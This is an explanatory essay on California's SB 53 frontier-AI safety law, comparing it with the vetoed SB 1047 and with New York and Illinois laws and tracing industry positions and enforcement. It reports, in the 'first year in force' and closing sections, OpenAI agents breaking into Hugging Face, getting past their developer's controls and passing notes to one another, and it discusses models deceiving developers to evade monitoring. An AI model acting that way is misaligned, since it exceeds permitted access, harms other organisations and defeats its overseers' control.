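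SB 53 explicitly includes the danger of a model escaping its developer's control, which SB 1047's list of critical harms never mentioned. Critics in 2024 had called this danger science fiction more often than any other.

The law's closest thing to a probability threshold is the phrase "foreseeable and material." It sets no percentage, so each company has to judge for itself whether a disaster is likely enough to count.

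### What developers must publish and report

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company decides what to write about each subject, but once it has published the framework, it breaks the law if it does not comply. It can change the framework, but it must publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

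This arrangement gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a company that promises little is less likely to break its promises. Public comparison with competitors may encourage companies to be more specific, at least if they care about their reputation.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and how to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 does not require test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, as SB 1047 did.

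Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a company can be badly wrong about its model without breaking the law.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

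- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

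Only the last of these covers a near miss. If thieves stole the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until somebody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

The new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers about a violation of the law or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that a warning contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning. The San Francisco Public Press's word "illusion" is therefore too harsh for safety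 staff, but it is closer to the truth for engineers on other teams, because they have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of danger alone.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties but face no fine under that clause.

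### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
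| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None; the company must follow its own framework |
| Safety framework | Required before training; redacted copy published | Large developers publish and follow one |
| Tests before release | Required, with records that others could use to repeat them | Summaries of whatever assessments the framework calls for |
| Unreasonably risky models | Release barred | Release allowed |
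| Full shutdown | Company must be able to do it | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; the company describes its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk | Within 15 days, mostly after actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of safety incidents |
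| Penalties and damages | Up to 10 or 30 percent of computing cost after harm or an imminent threat; damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Identity checks on large customers | Dropped |
| Updating the thresholds | State agency, with approval from a nine-member board | Department of Technology advises; the legislature decides |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

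SB 53 kept some form of SB 1047's framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Most of the duties it dropped would have required a company to act on a danger, or allowed outsiders to check that the company had done so.

After the bill passed, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stressed that it "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The bill does not remove existing liability either, so the victims of a disaster could still sue a developer for negligence, and a broken promise in the developer's framework might help their case.

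### The case for the bill in 2025

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its 2024 analysis of SB 1047 with extinction. Its July 2025 analysis of SB 53 opens with models that might help cure a disease or design a pandemic. The committee mentions extinction only much later, when it cites the 2023 statement in a passage on loss of control. It gives no probability for any of the harms.

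The committee adopted some of its opponents' language, describing mass harm by malicious people and loss of control over AI as "more speculative risks" than deepfakes or bias, which had already hurt people. It then used the international review's "evidence dilemma" to argue that legislators should manage uncertainty rather than treat it as a reason to do nothing. That argument is easier to defend for a disclosure law than for one that could keep a product off the market.

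The committee's examples were uneven. In a class at MIT, students using chatbots took less than an hour to identify four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots explained how someone might make them. The committee mentions no comparison group using only the internet, a gap Kapoor and colleagues had found in earlier studies. In another example, researchers changed a drug-discovery system to seek toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. But SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover that kind of specialized system. The example fits Newsom's 2024 complaint about small models better than it fits the bill.

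OpenAI had supplied stronger evidence in April 2025, when it wrote, with little commercial reason to do so, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Between July and September, legislators weakened the bill's statement of the danger. The July text said there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks if developers were careless. The final law says only that "there is concern". The expert group had reported in June that the evidence was growing, so the new wording looks more like part of the compromise than a response to new facts.

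Wiener also used mild language. In July he spoke of supporting AI's "huge potential benefits while guarding against material risks", The American Bazaar reported. His co-sponsor Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, promoted a "trust-but-verify" approach. After the bill passed, his office published a release that gave much of its space to software founders who liked the bill. Stuart Russell gave its strongest warning, saying that AI "could potentially cause catastrophes in the near future" and that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. The release contains no percentages and does not mention extinction.

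Newsom (2025) used even milder language in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, referring to "potential risks" and "critical safety incidents" but never using the word "catastrophic". He had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He now wrote that the expert report provided "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively", although the report contained no forecast of its own.

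Newsom's other two main objections to SB 1047 apply almost equally to SB 53. The new law also applies regardless of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. It selects models by the computing power used to train them, which could give voters the same "false sense of security" about dangerous models it doesn't cover. The law does require the Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year, and the legislature acknowledged that smaller models might need another law. Still, Newsom signed the bill, which suggests that these features mattered less to him in 2024 than the burdens SB 1047 would have placed on companies.

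Li, Chayes and Cuéllar jointly endorsed the law in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

### Companies and trade groups

Anthropic, which had never quite endorsed SB 1047, asked the legislature to pass SB 53. In a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, it favored disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did. It argued that without a law, companies with more powerful models might be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

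SB 53 is close to what Anthropic wanted in July 2024, and it matches four of the requests that legislators refused at the time, including a 15-day deadline for incident reports. But it leaves out shared liability, which Anthropic had proposed to give skeptical companies a reason to write good frameworks.

OpenAI and Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, appear as neither supporters nor opponents in the September analysis. They may still have taken a side, since a company can lobby the governor directly or leave the lobbying to a trade association.

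In its letter on the July text of SB 53, the Chamber of Progress still complained of "hypothetical scenarios" and of planning for misuse that was "speculative or unrealistic". It wanted companies to deal with "actual, demonstrable harms", and it repeated the prediction that regulation could drive AI development out of California. It also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in the July text.

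The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it, but they shared its goal and welcomed the changes so far. They complained that the bill focused on large companies and neglected "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". This was a convenient argument, since a bill that covered small developers would have drawn more opposition. Even so, three of the industry's main associations had stated in writing that some models could cause catastrophic harm.

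Their remaining objections were mostly about burdens. They thought a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing one. They feared that criminals or foreign governments would steal the confidential summaries from the state. They also saw no reason to write special whistleblower rules for one industry.

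Opposition to SB 53 probably softened more because of its weaker duties than because supporters argued for it differently. The trade groups credited the amendments for their change in tone, and nearly all the late amendments reduced what companies had to do. The Chamber of Progress kept calling the harms hypothetical even after supporters had stopped talking about extinction. The fight of 2024 also did not return, even though the bill's text named loss of control.

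The expert report still helped. It gave Newsom a reason to sign something, and the trade groups quoted it when they asked for changes, so the dispute became about how to follow the report rather than whether any danger existed. Large developers had also grown used to publishing frameworks since 2023, so a duty to publish one was less of a burden than it once would have been. These changes all happened at about the same time, and nobody can separate their effects precisely.

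### The first year in force

Route Fifty reported that by February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published frameworks to comply with the law. Publication is the easiest of the law's duties to check.

The law kept incident reports mostly out of public view in 2026. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary until 2027, when the Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due. During the law's first year, the public therefore had to rely mainly on what companies chose to disclose.

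The most serious known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, fits the law's definitions poorly. Published accounts mention no deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. The agents got past OpenAI's controls and passed notes to one another. Lawyers could dispute whether this amounted to "deceptive techniques" against the company and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests would probably not apply, because the agents were being tested on hacking rather than deception.

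Earlier bills would have more clearly required a report. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a loss of control that damaged property, and a break-in at another company's servers might well have counted. SB 1047 covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, but a less forthcoming company might use the lack of a clear requirement to avoid disclosing a similar incident.

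The duty to report a newly crossed danger threshold would also have mattered in 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. A large developer still has to summarize such results when it releases a model. If it keeps the model for its own use, the public may hear nothing, and the state gets only a confidential summary, normally every three months.

Enforcement is likely to be hardest when a company's disclosures are poor rather than missing. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, but poor analysis does not by itself break SB 53 if the company followed its framework and its statements were honest and reasonable. Danger thresholds could also lead to disputes, since METR and Anthropic might not agree on when a model had crossed one. If a framework attaches a duty to such a threshold, the Attorney General could in principle ask a court to decide whether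 a model had crossed it, a technical question on which the company's own specialists might disagree.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's.

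In July 2025 the California committee also described New York's bill as requiring independent audits. That requirement was evidently dropped, since Senator Scott Wiener's office credits Illinois with the first law to require outside safety auditors. The Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits would have begun in 2026 under SB 1047, and in 2030 under SB 53 had California not removed them from the bill. An audit could address the main weakness of the California law, that companies largely assess themselves.

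Congress could override all three laws. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported that a federal moratorium on state AI laws was "back in play" in September 2025, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision. In *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, Lima-Strong (2025) thought SB 53 might become a model for other states unless Washington blocked it. Other states followed, and in 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte was still promoting a federal bill to override their laws.

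SB 53 makes some allowance for this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is about as strict or stricter. Newsom asked the legislature to align the law with any national standards that matched or exceeded its protections. A federal law that overrode the states but set no such standards would remove California's duties without replacing them. SB 53 itself overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

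### The call to slow down

After the Hugging Face break-in and the unveiling of GPT-6 Astra, the lawmakers behind the three state laws called on the leading companies in a letter to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would develop more powerful models only at an agreed pace until safety research caught up, and outsiders would verify that they kept to that pace. Wiener, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores and Illinois Representative Daniel Didech had not written such a framework into their laws. New York Senator Andrew Gounardes and Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen also signed the letter.

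The lawmakers based their case on what the agents had already done, which they called a "warning shot". They wrote that much of the country's digital infrastructure was at risk if researchers could not reliably stop models from "going rogue". Wiener had set aside "Terminator" scenarios in 2024, but he was now warning about models that acted on their own.

The three said that an agreement between companies would not replace action by governments, but that companies should not keep racing while governments caught up. The agreement would bind only the companies that joined, and any company would have a reason to refuse if it expected a competitor to stay out. Under SB 53, California can make a company publish its reasons for going ahead but cannot require it to slow down.
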